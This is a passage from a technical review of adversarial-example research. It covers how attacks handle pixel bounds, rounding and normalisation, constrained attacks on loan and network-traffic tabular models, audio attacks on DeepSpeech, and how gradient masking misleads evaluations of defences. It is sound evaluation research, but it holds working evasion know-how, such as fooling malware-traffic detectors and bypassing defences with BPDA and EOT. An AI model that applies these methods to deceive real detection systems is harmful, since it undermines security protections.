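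The results across datasets also suggest that tanh isn't the main cause. If slow pixels near the bounds were the problem, Carlini and Wagner's attack should do worst on MNIST and best on photographs. But in Rony and colleagues' long runs, it beat DDN by 2% on MNIST and lost by about 30% on ImageNet. Tanh could still be the main cause in short attacks, where the slow pixels have less time to recover.

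*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating the effects of an attack's parts. It rebuilt FMN so that the user can swap the loss, the optimiser and the step-size schedule, and it used an automatic search to choose the settings for each combination. The search runs the attack with a few settings, fits a statistical model that predicts the median distortion for others, and tries the most promising ones next. On 12 robust models, the tuned attacks found smaller changes than the attacks they were compared with. Every version projects onto the norm ball and then clips to the box, so the experiments show the value of choosing the other parts well but don't test the choice of box method.

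### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In the most recent large comparison, Scionis and colleagues build ensembles of minimum-norm attacks rather than naming a single best attack. For each image, they keep the smallest change that any member finds. They start with no attacks and repeatedly allocate passes to whichever attack adds the most optimality per pass. Some members get only 100 or 200 passes, because running them longer rarely improves the result.

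They compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 defences that they hadn't used to build the ensembles. In l2, an ensemble with 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In l1, the count rose from 8 with 4,000 passes to all 13 with 12,000, and in l∞ it reached 10. The ensembles combine attacks with different losses, steps and searches, so this is good evidence for running several attacks, but it doesn't show which box method to use.

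Scionis and colleagues also found that a defence's rank depends on the budget. When they used l2 budgets other than the standard one on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. Comparing box methods at a single budget could mislead in the same way, because one method may be better at finding very small changes and another at fooling the most resistant images.

A 2025 study by Roith and colleagues provides a little more evidence that flat regions in the loss hurt an attack. Their black-box attacks move a group of candidate images instead of following a gradient. One of the ways they list to enforce the norm budget creates regions where different inputs have equal loss, and they report that this slightly worsens the results. That method enforces the norm ball rather than the box, but the mechanism is the same as with a clip inside the loss.

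The October 2026 study of l1 attacks by Shirian and colleagues is the closest recent work to a controlled test. It compared capping each pixel during the search with clipping at the end, and changed only how the attack enforced the cap. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains in success are less than three points wide, so chance can't explain the gains. The comparison doesn't include a tanh change of variables, a penalty or a clip inside the loss.

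Without the extra cap, their results are rough evidence that the choice of projection may matter little between good attacks. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an l1 budget of 4, l1-APGD, which projects exactly, succeeded on 96.2%, and FMN, which projects onto the ball and then clips, succeeded on 95.7%. The full AutoAttack package reached 98.5%. The gap between l1-APGD and FMN is only five images, and the two attacks also differ in ways other than projection.

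### The missing ablation

An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of a system and keeps the rest fixed. Carlini and Wagner's table is an ablation of the box method, but it covers one small dataset and very long runs. A modern version could run as follows:

1. Use one objective for every method, such as the margin loss plus squared l2 distance, with the same search over c and the same optimiser.
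2. Change only the box method: clip after every step, clip inside the loss, add a penalty, or use tanh. Include a version of clipping whose momentum remembers only real moves.
3. Tune the step size separately for each method, because a step in a tanh variable and the same step in a pixel value change the image by different amounts.
4. Start every method from the same image, with black and white pixels moved slightly inside the range, as tanh requires.
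5. Stop after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and record the closest valid adversarial image each time.
6. Repeat this on MNIST and on photographs, with ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

A fixed-budget l∞ version would be even cleaner, because it needs no c, and clipping, penalties and tanh can all enforce each pixel's interval directly. Mura and colleagues' modular code would be a convenient starting point, since users can already swap every part except the projection.

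An evaluation should compare methods image by image, count failures as infinite distances, and report the success rate at every perturbation budget. Comparing outcomes on the same images makes small differences easier to detect. If two methods have different outcomes on 3% of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is about half a percentage point, so a one-point gap would be borderline significant. With 10,000 images, the standard error falls below 0.2 points.

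Such an experiment could refute the theory's predictions. Tanh should do worse mainly in short runs on images with many black and white pixels, and catch up given thousands of steps. Ordinary clipping with momentum should do worse only in very short runs. The clipped objective should do worse even in long runs, because a pixel that enters a flat region may never leave it. If tanh still did worse on photographs after 10,000 steps, slow-moving pixels near the bounds would be a poor explanation.

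## Rounding, normalised inputs and data other than images

Most of the attacks described so far allow any pixel value between 0 and 1, but an 8-bit image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so it can represent only multiples of 1/255. If an attack returns 0.5030 for a pixel, the file stores 128, and the model receives 128/255 ≈ 0.5020.

Rounding to the nearest whole number moves a value by at most half a step, which is 1/510 or about 0.002. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the largest l2 change that rounding can cause is

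√3072 / 510 = 55.4 / 510 ≈ 0.109

Rounding changes an image most when every value lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers. If the rounding errors are instead spread evenly within half a step either way, the typical l2 change is √(3072/12) / 255 = 16/255, or about 0.063. For comparison, DDN and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed mean l2 changes of about 0.15 to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

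### Why rounding undoes small changes

A minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, so rounding can restore the correct label even if it removes only a small part of the perturbation. How much it removes depends on how far the attack moved each value, measured in grey levels (steps of 1/255).

On CIFAR-10, an l2 change of 0.15 works out at about 0.7 grey levels per value. At this size, rounding errors act much like random noise and mostly cancel along any one direction, such as the gradient, where the typical error is only about 0.001. An image exactly on the decision boundary has a roughly even chance of returning to its original class when rounded, but one slightly past the boundary is fairly likely to stay misclassified.

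For photographs, by contrast, an l2 change of 0.4 spread over Inception v3's 268,203 input values amounts to only 0.2 grey levels per value, and rounding cancels any change below half a level. If the changes follow a normal distribution, rounding returns about 99% of the values to their originals and removes about five sixths of the change's effect on a linear score.

Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, calculated when rounding shrinks or enlarges changes in random directions. On average, rounding shrinks the change if the mean squared change per value is below 0.08 squared grey levels. At Inception v3's input size, that is an l2 change of about 0.57 with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. For the fast gradient sign method, rounding erases the whole change if ε is below half a grey level, and enlarges it to a full level if ε is between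 a half and one.

Rounding affects fixed-budget l∞ attacks much less. If the budget is a whole number of grey levels, such as 8/255, both ends of each pixel's allowed interval are also whole grey levels, so rounding does not change the many pixels that finish at an end. Rounding can push an l2 attack slightly over its budget. On CIFAR-10, it typically increases an l2 change from 0.500 to 0.504.

### Success rates before and after rounding

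Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 published attack tools, converted the results to whole numbers and retested them. For 14 of the tools, some attacks that had succeeded failed after the conversion. The table gives success rates for some of the attacks they ran on 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Attack | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
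| Kurakin and colleagues' iterative attack | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD, a black-box version of PGD | 100% | 53% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner, l2 | 100% | 10% |
| ZOO | 58% | 6% |

The attacks can't be compared fairly across rows because the networks differ, but the drop within each row shows how rounding affected that attack. The iterative attack lost no successes because it changes every pixel by exactly one grey level per step. The Foolbox library's version lost 90% of its successes. It ends with a binary search between the original and the altered image, which produces fractional values.

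The 10% for Carlini and Wagner's attack comes from code that omits the greedy search in their published method. Carlini and Wagner round each value to the nearest whole number. If the attack then fails, they run a greedy search over whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time. They write that this search never failed, and their reported success rates include it. When Bu and colleagues ran the version with greedy search, using the settings recommended for MNIST, far more examples survived, with no increase in distortion.

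### Attacks that produce whole numbers

DDN avoids the problem by rounding after every step, so it only tests images that a file can store. Bonnet and colleagues leave the attack unchanged and improve the rounding by allowing each value to go either down or up to the next whole number. Ordinary rounding always cancels a pixel increase of 0.3 grey levels, but their method can raise the pixel by a full level if, based on the gradient, this helps enough.

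Each of an image's n values can be rounded up or down, which gives about 2ⁿ possible images, far too many to try. *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2022) minimises the rounding error while requiring that the image still fool the model, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to handle that requirement. The paper reports no extra distortion, and its method also works for JPEG files. *DMS* (2024) also uses the gradient to decide which way to round each pixel.

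A black-box attacker has no gradient to guide the rounding. Bu and colleagues therefore search whole-number changes directly:

1. Draw random whole-number changes within the l∞ budget, add them to the image and clip to the range from 0 to 255.
2. Query the model and keep the changes that bring it closest to an error.
3. Pick one of these good changes and, for some randomly chosen pixels, narrow the range of values to exclude many of the bad ones.
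4. Draw new values for those pixels from the narrower ranges, and repeat.

This attack succeeded on close to 100% of images. It also fooled the winning defence from the NIPS 2017 competition every time.

### Does an attacker have to round?

A report on the NIPS 2017 competition describes a setting in which the attacker can choose the exact 32-bit numbers that enter the model. Bonnet and colleagues object that someone who uploads a picture to a website has to send a file, which the website's software turns into numbers. An attacker who could insert arbitrary numbers into the model would also have no reason to keep them within the valid range. They add that a defender could block most published attacks just by checking whether the input values are multiples of 1/255. They found that 88% of 25 papers on adversarial examples at two 2019 computer vision conferences proposed attacks whose output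 was not a digital image.

Their argument is convincing for claims about real attackers. Ignoring the rounding does less harm when testing a defence, because the continuous feasible set contains every whole-number image, so a perfect search of it could only make the model look weaker. But ignoring the rounding distorts comparisons between attacks. In Rony and colleagues' tests, DDN rounded its images while its competitors did not have to, so its lead on ImageNet is, if anything, understated.

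### Bounds after normalisation

Many classifiers rescale pixel values before the first layer. A common method subtracts a mean m and divides by a standard deviation s, with separate constants for each colour channel:

u = (x − m) / s

The valid range for u is then −m/s to (1 − m)/s. The table uses the usual constants for ImageNet models in PyTorch.

| Channel | m | s | Valid range of u | Pixel values left if u is clipped to [0,1] |
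|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.12 to 2.25 | 0.485 to 0.714 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.04 to 2.43 | 0.456 to 0.680 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.80 to 2.64 | 0.406 to 0.631 |

Clipping the normalised input u to [0,1] is an easy mistake. It forces every pixel into a narrow band of middle tones, and the effect on measured robustness depends on the order of the clips. If the attacker clips to [0,1] last, the red value of a black pixel jumps to 0.485, about 15 times the usual l∞ budget of 8/255. The model may misclassify the washed-out image and appear less robust than it is. If the attacker clips to the norm ball last, dark values outside the band always end up ε brighter and bright ones ε darker, whatever the gradient. The attack then controls few of the pixels, so the model appears more robust than it is.

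The budget needs converting as well. In the red channel, a change of 8/255 in x is a change of 0.137 in u. An attacker who applies 8/255 to u directly can change x by only 1.8/255.

Other models use other scales. Bu and colleagues list one version of Inception v3 with inputs from −0.5 to 0.5 and another with inputs from −1 to 1. Some networks take pixel values from 0 to 255 with only the mean subtracted. Clipping these inputs to [0,1] would leave every pixel within one grey level of the mean.

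The safest remedy is to treat the rescaling as the model's first layer. The attacker then works with ordinary pixel values, and the division by s is included in the gradient through the chain rule. Bonnet and colleagues do this so that every attack they test runs on the 0 to 255 scale.

### Tables with relations between columns

In a table of loan applications, one column may run from 0 to 1 and another from 1,000 to 40,000. Clipping still works if each column has its own bounds, but it doesn't ensure that columns for whole numbers or categories hold valid values, that columns outside the attacker's control stay unchanged, or that columns that depend on each other stay consistent.

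Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the example of a monthly loan instalment I, which follows from the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L·R·(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332. If an attack lowers the loan to 9,500 and leaves the instalment at 332, both values are within their bounds, but no real application could contain them together, because the instalment on 9,500 would be 316.

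Each rule of the form a ≤ b becomes a penalty max(0, a − b), and each rule a = b becomes |a − b|. The gradient attack C-PGD subtracts these penalties from the loss it maximises. A second attack, MoEvA2, works without gradients by recombining and mutating a population of altered rows and keeping those that do best on misclassification, distance and rule violations. The table shows results for neural networks on loan applications (LCLD) and network traffic (CTU-13), where the attacker wants the model to accept a rejected loan or to miss malicious traffic.

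| Dataset and attack | Fools the model | Obeys the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, PGD | 22.2% | 0% | 0% |
| LCLD, C-PGD | 22.0% | 61.7% | 9.9% |
| LCLD, MoEvA2 | 99.9% | 100% | 97.5% |
| CTU-13, PGD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CTU-13, PGD then a solver | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CTU-13, C-PGD | 17.6% | 0% | 0% |
| CTU-13, MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On CTU-13, ordinary PGD fools the model every time but never produces a valid row. Repairing the finished rows with a solver makes them all valid, but then none of them fools the model. Shirian and colleagues' l1 attacks also lost many of their successes when the examples were corrected only at the end.

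In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) improved the gradient attack C-PGD by adding Auto-PGD's step-size rule and momentum. Their version, CAPGD, also recalculates any column that a formula determines, such as the instalment, after each step. They count an invalid row as a failed attack. On LCLD, C-PGD did not lower one network's accuracy of 68.3%, but CAPGD reduced it to 0.2%.

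CAPGD did not reduce the accuracy of any of the five networks on the CTU traffic data, which has 360 relations between columns. The search-based attack reduced one network's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. The researchers therefore run CAPGD first because it is fast, then use the slower search on the rows where CAPGD fails. Even this combination can overestimate a network's accuracy if it stops too early. With ten times as many search steps, the accuracy of two more CTU networks fell to zero, one of them from 94.0%.

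*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) adapts PGD to columns with different scales. If a column's values span a range R, its budget is εR and its step is αR. The attack rounds whole-number columns, and for a categorical column it picks the category with the largest total gradient so far. Rounding after every step would undo any step shorter than half a unit. With the paper's settings, a column running from 0 to 100 moves by 0.03 per step, so the code presumably keeps the unrounded value between steps.

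A solver then changes as few columns as it can to satisfy rules that an algorithm mined from the training data. On a phishing dataset, this repair raised the share of CaFA's rows that both fooled the model and obeyed the rules from 77.7% to 87.6%. For a tuned version of PGD, the share rose from 3.3% to 67.1%. Repair at the end can therefore work, especially if the attack already produces values of the right type and range.

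The reliability of such figures depends on the list of rules. The rules in that test came from an older mining method. When Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately corrupted rows of a banking dataset, rules from this method caught only 7.9% of them. Their preferred rules caught 75.1%, but also rejected 11.7% of genuine rows. In a more realistic test, they tried to rebuild 11 real phishing pages to match the attack's output, and about 55% of the pages then evaded the detector. The preferred rules gave no improvement over changing fewer columns.

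Many researchers check less than this. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, 33 of 53 studies considered which columns an attacker can change. The review also cites a finding that up to 99% of the rows from generative models broke the rules.

### Audio samples

Sound is closer to images, because every sample has the same range. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a speech transcription system, using recordings with 16-bit samples. They gave the valid range as −32,768 to 32,768 and enforced it by clipping, but the upper limit should be 32,767, the largest value a signed 16-bit number can hold. The scale also affects the step size for the Adam optimiser, which they set to 10, a thousand times the default of 0.01 in their image attack.

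The attack produced the chosen transcription every time. On average, the added sound peaked 31 decibels below the recording, at about 1/35 of its height. In a recording that peaks at 10,000, the change would peak at about 280. Rounding moves each sample by at most 0.5, so it matters far less than in an 8-bit photograph.

Other processing does much more damage. Random noise too weak to affect the transcription of normal recordings can remove the chosen phrase, and the examples stop working when a loudspeaker plays them to a microphone. Carlini and Wagner made some examples that still work after noise is added, with about 10 decibels more distortion, and others that still work after MP3 compression, with about 15 decibels more. MP3 compression has no useful gradient, so they ran the real compression but calculated the gradient as if compression left the sound unchanged. Individual steps are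 often wrong, but the errors average out over many steps.

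## How gradient masking misleads the evaluation of defences

An attack can fail on an image that has an adversarial example nearby, and the evaluator then counts that image as robust, which raises measured robust accuracy. Sometimes the attack fails because the model's gradients don't lead towards the adversarial example, and the evaluator needs another loss or another way of estimating the gradient. In other cases the gradients are good but the attack uses them badly, for instance by letting pixels drift to values where a clip sets their derivatives to zero, and the attack itself has to be fixed.

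### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and colleagues had proposed. It uses a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defence takes four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as T = 100.
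2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get an 80% chance of being a seven and a 20% chance of being a one.
3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce these probabilities, again at T = 100.
4. Set T back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

The masking comes from the change of temperature in step 4. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger. Suppose an ordinary two-class network gives the correct class a logit 5 higher than the wrong class's, which leaves the wrong class a probability of 0.7%. The distilled network needs a gap of 500 to produce the same probability at T = 100. At T = 1, that gap gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, so the two probabilities round to exactly 1 and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic.

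Both weights in the cross-entropy gradient are then zero, so the gradient gives an untargeted attack no direction to follow. The same rounding affects a targeted attack if its code computes the target's probability first and then takes the logarithm. Carlini and Wagner measured the growth of the logits and found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

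Earlier attacks had succeeded about 95% of the time on ordinary networks and 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. In the original evaluation on MNIST, the attack success rate fell from 91% at a distillation temperature of T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, so the defence appeared to grow stronger as the temperature rose. Carlini and Wagner's three attacks, for the l0, l2 and l∞ norms, succeeded on every image. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, there was almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and how far their l2 attack had to move an image.

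### The loss explains the recovery

Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack differs from earlier ones in both its loss and its box method, so its 100% success doesn't show which change mattered. They isolated the effect of the loss in a smaller experiment with L-BFGS, the solver that Szegedy and colleagues had used, which handles the bounds itself. With cross-entropy, L-BFGS stopped without making progress on distilled networks, but with the margin loss it no longer failed. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also fixed the failure, because it undoes the growth in the logits that caused the rounding.

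The choice of box method made no difference to success on ordinary networks either, because all three methods in the MNIST comparison always succeeded with both of these losses.

An attack that uses logits can still fail on a distilled network. JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, failed even in the version that uses logits. This version treats a change to any logit as equally important, even if the class is so unlikely that the change can't affect the prediction, and distillation makes such changes 100 times larger. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they couldn't explain why.

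Distillation may have helped a little. For random targets, the mean l2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. These increases are far smaller than would be expected from a fall in attack success from 95% to 0.5%.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Distillation masks gradients as an unintended numerical side effect. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences whose construction makes the gradient useless, and sorts these obfuscated gradients into three kinds, each with its own countermeasure.

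**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because part of the defence has no useful derivative. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few grey levels, its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defence g forwards but calculates the gradient as if g were a similar, smooth function. If g(x) is close to x, the simplest choice is to treat the derivative as 1, as Carlini and Wagner did with MP3 compression. The forward pass still has to use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both passes, the attack became much weaker or stopped working.

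**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that add randomness, for example by randomly transforming the image. Each gradient reflects only one random draw, so the attacker averages the gradients over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** appear when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. Over 100 rounds, a gradient that halves each round shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, and one that doubles each round grows by the same factor. The attacker can avoid this with a change of variables, x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker can then skip the loop and differentiate through h and the classifier. The tanh substitution works the same way, except that it produces only images inside the box.

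Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference, leaving out those with mathematical guarantees. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Within the attack budgets their designers had chosen, accuracy fell to zero for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. For three of the seven, the figures leave out adversarial training that the designers had added. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and their accuracy under attack was 47% and 15%.

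These attacks used ordinary PGD for l∞ and Carlini and Wagner's objective for l2. The improvement came from better gradients, and Athalye and colleagues thought the choice of optimiser mattered far less than whether the attack was iterative.

They also list five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterative one;
- an attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access;
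- an attack with an unlimited budget succeeds on less than 100% of images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

### When the attack is at fault

All five signs can also appear on a model with perfect gradients if the attack handles its constraints badly. Suppose an undefended linear classifier labels black-and-white digits with 784 pixels, and raising any pixel by 1 raises or lowers the correct class's lead by 0.05. The l∞ budget is 0.3. About half of the pixels are already at the bound in the direction that would help the attacker. The other 392 can each lower the lead by 0.015, so the best valid attack lowers it by 5.88.

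Suppose the attacker adds random noise to the starting image and clips only inside the loss. About half of the pixels start outside the box, where clipping makes the derivative zero, and a fixed-budget attack has no distance term to bring them back. Only about 196 of the useful pixels can move, so the lead falls by 2.94. Every image with a lead between 2.94 and 5.88 then counts as robust, although the classifier has no defence and its gradient is exact. Clipping the starting image after adding the noise would have avoided this error.

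A saturated tanh can stop pixels from changing in the same way. Projecting onto the ball and then the box has a milder effect, which probably contributed to the overestimates of l1 robustness that Croce and Hein found.

An evaluator can tell the two causes apart by computing the gradient with respect to both the valid image that enters the model and the variable that the optimiser changes. If many pixels have a useful gradient with respect to the image but a zero gradient with respect to the optimiser's variable, the cause is the constraint handling. If the gradient is already zero with respect to the image, the cause is the model or the loss.

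Some attacks also find an adversarial example but fail to return it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image of the run. If the attack crossed the decision boundary at step 30 and stepped back over it at step 40, the library reported a failure. An attack can avoid this error by saving the best image it finds during the run and returning that one.

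### Giving the attacker the whole box

The most convincing of the five warning signs is an unlimited attack that fails. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an l∞ ball of radius 1 covers the whole box, so the attacker can replace the image with any other valid image. If a network recognises blank ballot bubbles, there is at least one image it classifies as blank, and the attacker could submit that image in place of any filled bubble. Robust accuracy at this radius is therefore zero for any model that can predict more than one class. For an image with n pixel values, the radius needed to guarantee this is √n for l2 and n for l1.

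Mahmood and colleagues ran this test on their undefended ballot classifiers, which take 40 × 50 grey pixels as input. They trained some networks only on clear bubbles and others also on artificial marks close to the borderline. The table compares the share of 1,000 test images whose first PGD gradient was exactly zero with the accuracy under Auto-PGD with the full budget.

| Network and training images | First gradient zero | Accuracy left, cross-entropy | Accuracy left, margin loss |
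|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, clear bubbles | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Small network, borderline marks too | 49.8% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, borderline marks too | 17.9% | 64.4% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the two shares agree almost exactly, which suggests that the attack failed on the images whose gradients were zero. In the last row, ordinary PGD and Dong and colleagues' momentum attack both left 16.6%, close to the 17.9% with zero gradients. They left the same 16.6% at every budget from 4/255 upwards, because a larger budget doesn't help when a zero gradient keeps the attack from changing the image.

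Auto-PGD did worse on that network as its perturbation budget grew. It left accuracy at 16.8% with a budget of 4/255, 30.4% at 8/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because the larger ball contains every image in the smaller one. Auto-PGD's first step is as wide as the ball, so a larger budget probably moves images further into regions where the softmax has saturated.

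Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to rounding. For one image the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, and the network's software returned probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. A similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a tiny gradient. PGD uses only the sign of each derivative, so a tiny gradient can work as well as a large one, but a zero gradient stops it.

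To fix this, they replaced the loss in Auto-PGD with the plain margin and kept the rest of the attack. They chose the plain margin because Croce and Hein's rescaled version requires a third logit, and a ballot classifier has only two. With the plain margin, accuracy at the full budget fell to zero for all six kinds of model they tested, on both sets of training images.

One of their results remains odd. On the ResNet-20 that had seen only clear bubbles, the fast gradient sign method with cross-entropy cut accuracy to 0% at the full budget, while every iterative attack left it at 100%. A one-step attack that beats iterative ones is another warning sign of gradient masking. But if the first gradient was zero for every image, the one-step attack should have had no direction to follow either, so the implementations may have differed.

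### What the full budget can't reveal

An attack that passes the test may still be weak at smaller budgets. On Twins, an image transformer that had seen the borderline marks, the cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 0% at the full budget but only to 24.3% at 4/255. The margin loss reduced it to 1.1% at 4/255, so the cross-entropy attack overstated robustness at that budget by 23 points.

Failing it doesn't prove that the small-budget figure is wrong either. On the ResNet-20 with clear bubbles, the attack with cross-entropy failed as badly as possible and was useless, but its figure at 8/255 may have been right, since both losses left 100% at that budget.

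The test checks box handling well because the box is the only constraint left. However, it can't catch an attack that applies the ball projection and box clipping in the wrong order. Once the ball contains the whole box, clipping alone is the exact projection, so the error appears only when the evaluator returns to the normal budget.

The evaluator should also keep the box constraint on pixel values. If the attack may use pixel values of 5 or −3, it can succeed by finding invalid images. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) ran PGD without projecting onto the l∞ ball, and one published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, still kept some accuracy. The remaining accuracy is clear evidence that the attack failed, because the attacker had more freedom than the problem allows.

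### Checking a gradient by finite differences

An evaluator can test a gradient directly by changing one pixel i by a small amount h in each direction and comparing the losses:

( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is an image with a 1 at pixel i and zeros elsewhere. If a pixel is already black or white, the evaluator can move its value only inwards. If the result differs clearly from the derivative the software computed, the gradient is wrong. A full check takes two evaluations per pixel value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, so testing a few dozen values chosen at random is more practical.

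The check can pass even when the gradient is useless. If the softmax has rounded to 1 and 0, the change doesn't affect the loss, so both methods give zero. The evaluator has to compare logits to see that the model does respond. A clip inside the loss causes the same false agreement if the evaluator changes the optimiser's variable, so the check has to start from a valid image.

The size of h also matters. If a defence rounds pixels to steps of 0.1, changing a pixel by 0.0001 will nearly always have no effect, while changing it by 0.1 shows how the model responds. If the defence is random, the difference between two runs may be mostly noise unless the evaluator uses the same random draw for both.

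### Attacks that don't use the model's gradient

A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, which uses random search, can succeed even when a model's gradients are shattered or vanishing. It should do worse than a good gradient attack because it has less information. If it does better, as a gradient-free attack did on one model in Croce and Hein's l1 tests, the gradients are probably masked.

If the gradient-free attack does no better, that is weaker evidence against masking. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that two new defences had similar accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, and under a purely gradient-based attack, as one would expect without masking. But random search over thousands of pixels is inefficient, so both attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. The search also relies on comparing losses,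 so it can't tell which changes help if cross-entropy has rounded to zero everywhere nearby.

In a transfer attack, the attacker finds adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the defended one. Examples that only just fool the first model often fail on the second, so Carlini and Wagner raised κ, the margin by which the target class must beat every other class. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all examples transferred at κ = 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one required κ = 40, at which every example succeeded. The attack did not use the distilled network's gradient.

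A successful transfer proves that the adversarial examples exist, but a failed one is only weak evidence that they don't, because the two models may make different mistakes. A transferred image also has to stay within the budget, which is harder with a high κ because it requires larger changes.

### More steps and more starting points

Evaluators often run an attack for longer to see whether accuracy keeps falling. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* compares 500 steps with 1,000 and finds that accuracy levels off, which rules out the possibility that the attack stopped too early. Stopping too early is a common mistake, and Pintor and colleagues cite two defences whose designers tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.

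A plateau isn't proof of success, though, because an attack with a zero gradient plateaus at the first step. For this reason, attacks on the ballot networks would have looked converged.

Restarts help when the gradient is useful but leads to a poor local solution. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) uses 100 restarts, with starting noise that depends on the model's outputs so that the runs explore different directions. It also rescales the logits, to check that the result doesn't depend on their size, and raises the perturbation budget until accuracy reaches zero. These additions are sensible because they test for different faults. Mahmood and colleagues doubted that restarts alone would help, because zero gradients were so frequent in their networks that a random start could easily land on another point with zero gradient.

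### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines several of these checks. It runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the rescaled margin loss, FAB and Square Attack, and counts an image as robust only if none of them succeeds. The rescaled margin loss may still work when the softmax saturates, and neither it nor FAB is affected by the scale of the logits. Square Attack doesn't need the gradient, so it can be used when the gradient is useless. The user doesn't have to choose a step size, so a poor choice can't accidentally weaken the attack.

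AutoAttack still isn't tailored to the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that standard attacks with default settings aren't enough, because attacks developed against older defences might fail against a new one. The evaluator has to ask why the defence might stop an attack and then design one with that reason in mind.

An AutoAttack score also means little unless the evaluator says which model the package attacked. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) propose placing small trainable filters in front of a classifier and training them so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions. They report 74.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on one ImageNet network, compared with 84.7% on unaltered images. The attacker in that test knew the classifier but not the filters, so this was a transfer attack from the undefended model. The figure therefore isn't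 comparable with results from running AutoAttack on the whole defence.

Guesmi and Shafique also ran the relevant attacks, BPDA and EOT. They say that their defence doesn't mask gradients, because every filter is differentiable. But they also say that an attacker who combines gradients from several filters gets a noisy signal, which is close to Athalye and colleagues' description of stochastic gradients. Their theorem limits how well a change designed for one filter transfers to another, but it doesn't rule out a single change that works against all of them. With only four filters, an attacker could add up the losses through every filter and follow the exact gradient of the sum, without sampling.

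They also list FAB among the gradient-free attacks, although it computes its hyperplanes from gradients. Only Square Attack, the other attack in that group, provides an independent check for masking.

According to Pintor and colleagues, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. A transfer test that passes AutoAttack's output to a second model therefore includes unchanged images wherever the attack failed.

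### Six indicators of attack failure

Researchers often ignore written advice on evaluation. Pintor and colleagues note that 13 defences published after Carlini and colleagues' guidelines turned out to be less robust than claimed. They therefore wrote code that monitors an attack and raises one of six flags. The last column of the table lists a problem that each flag can miss.

| Flag | When it goes up | Suggested remedy | What it can miss |
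|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the computation fails | BPDA | tiny or misleading gradients |
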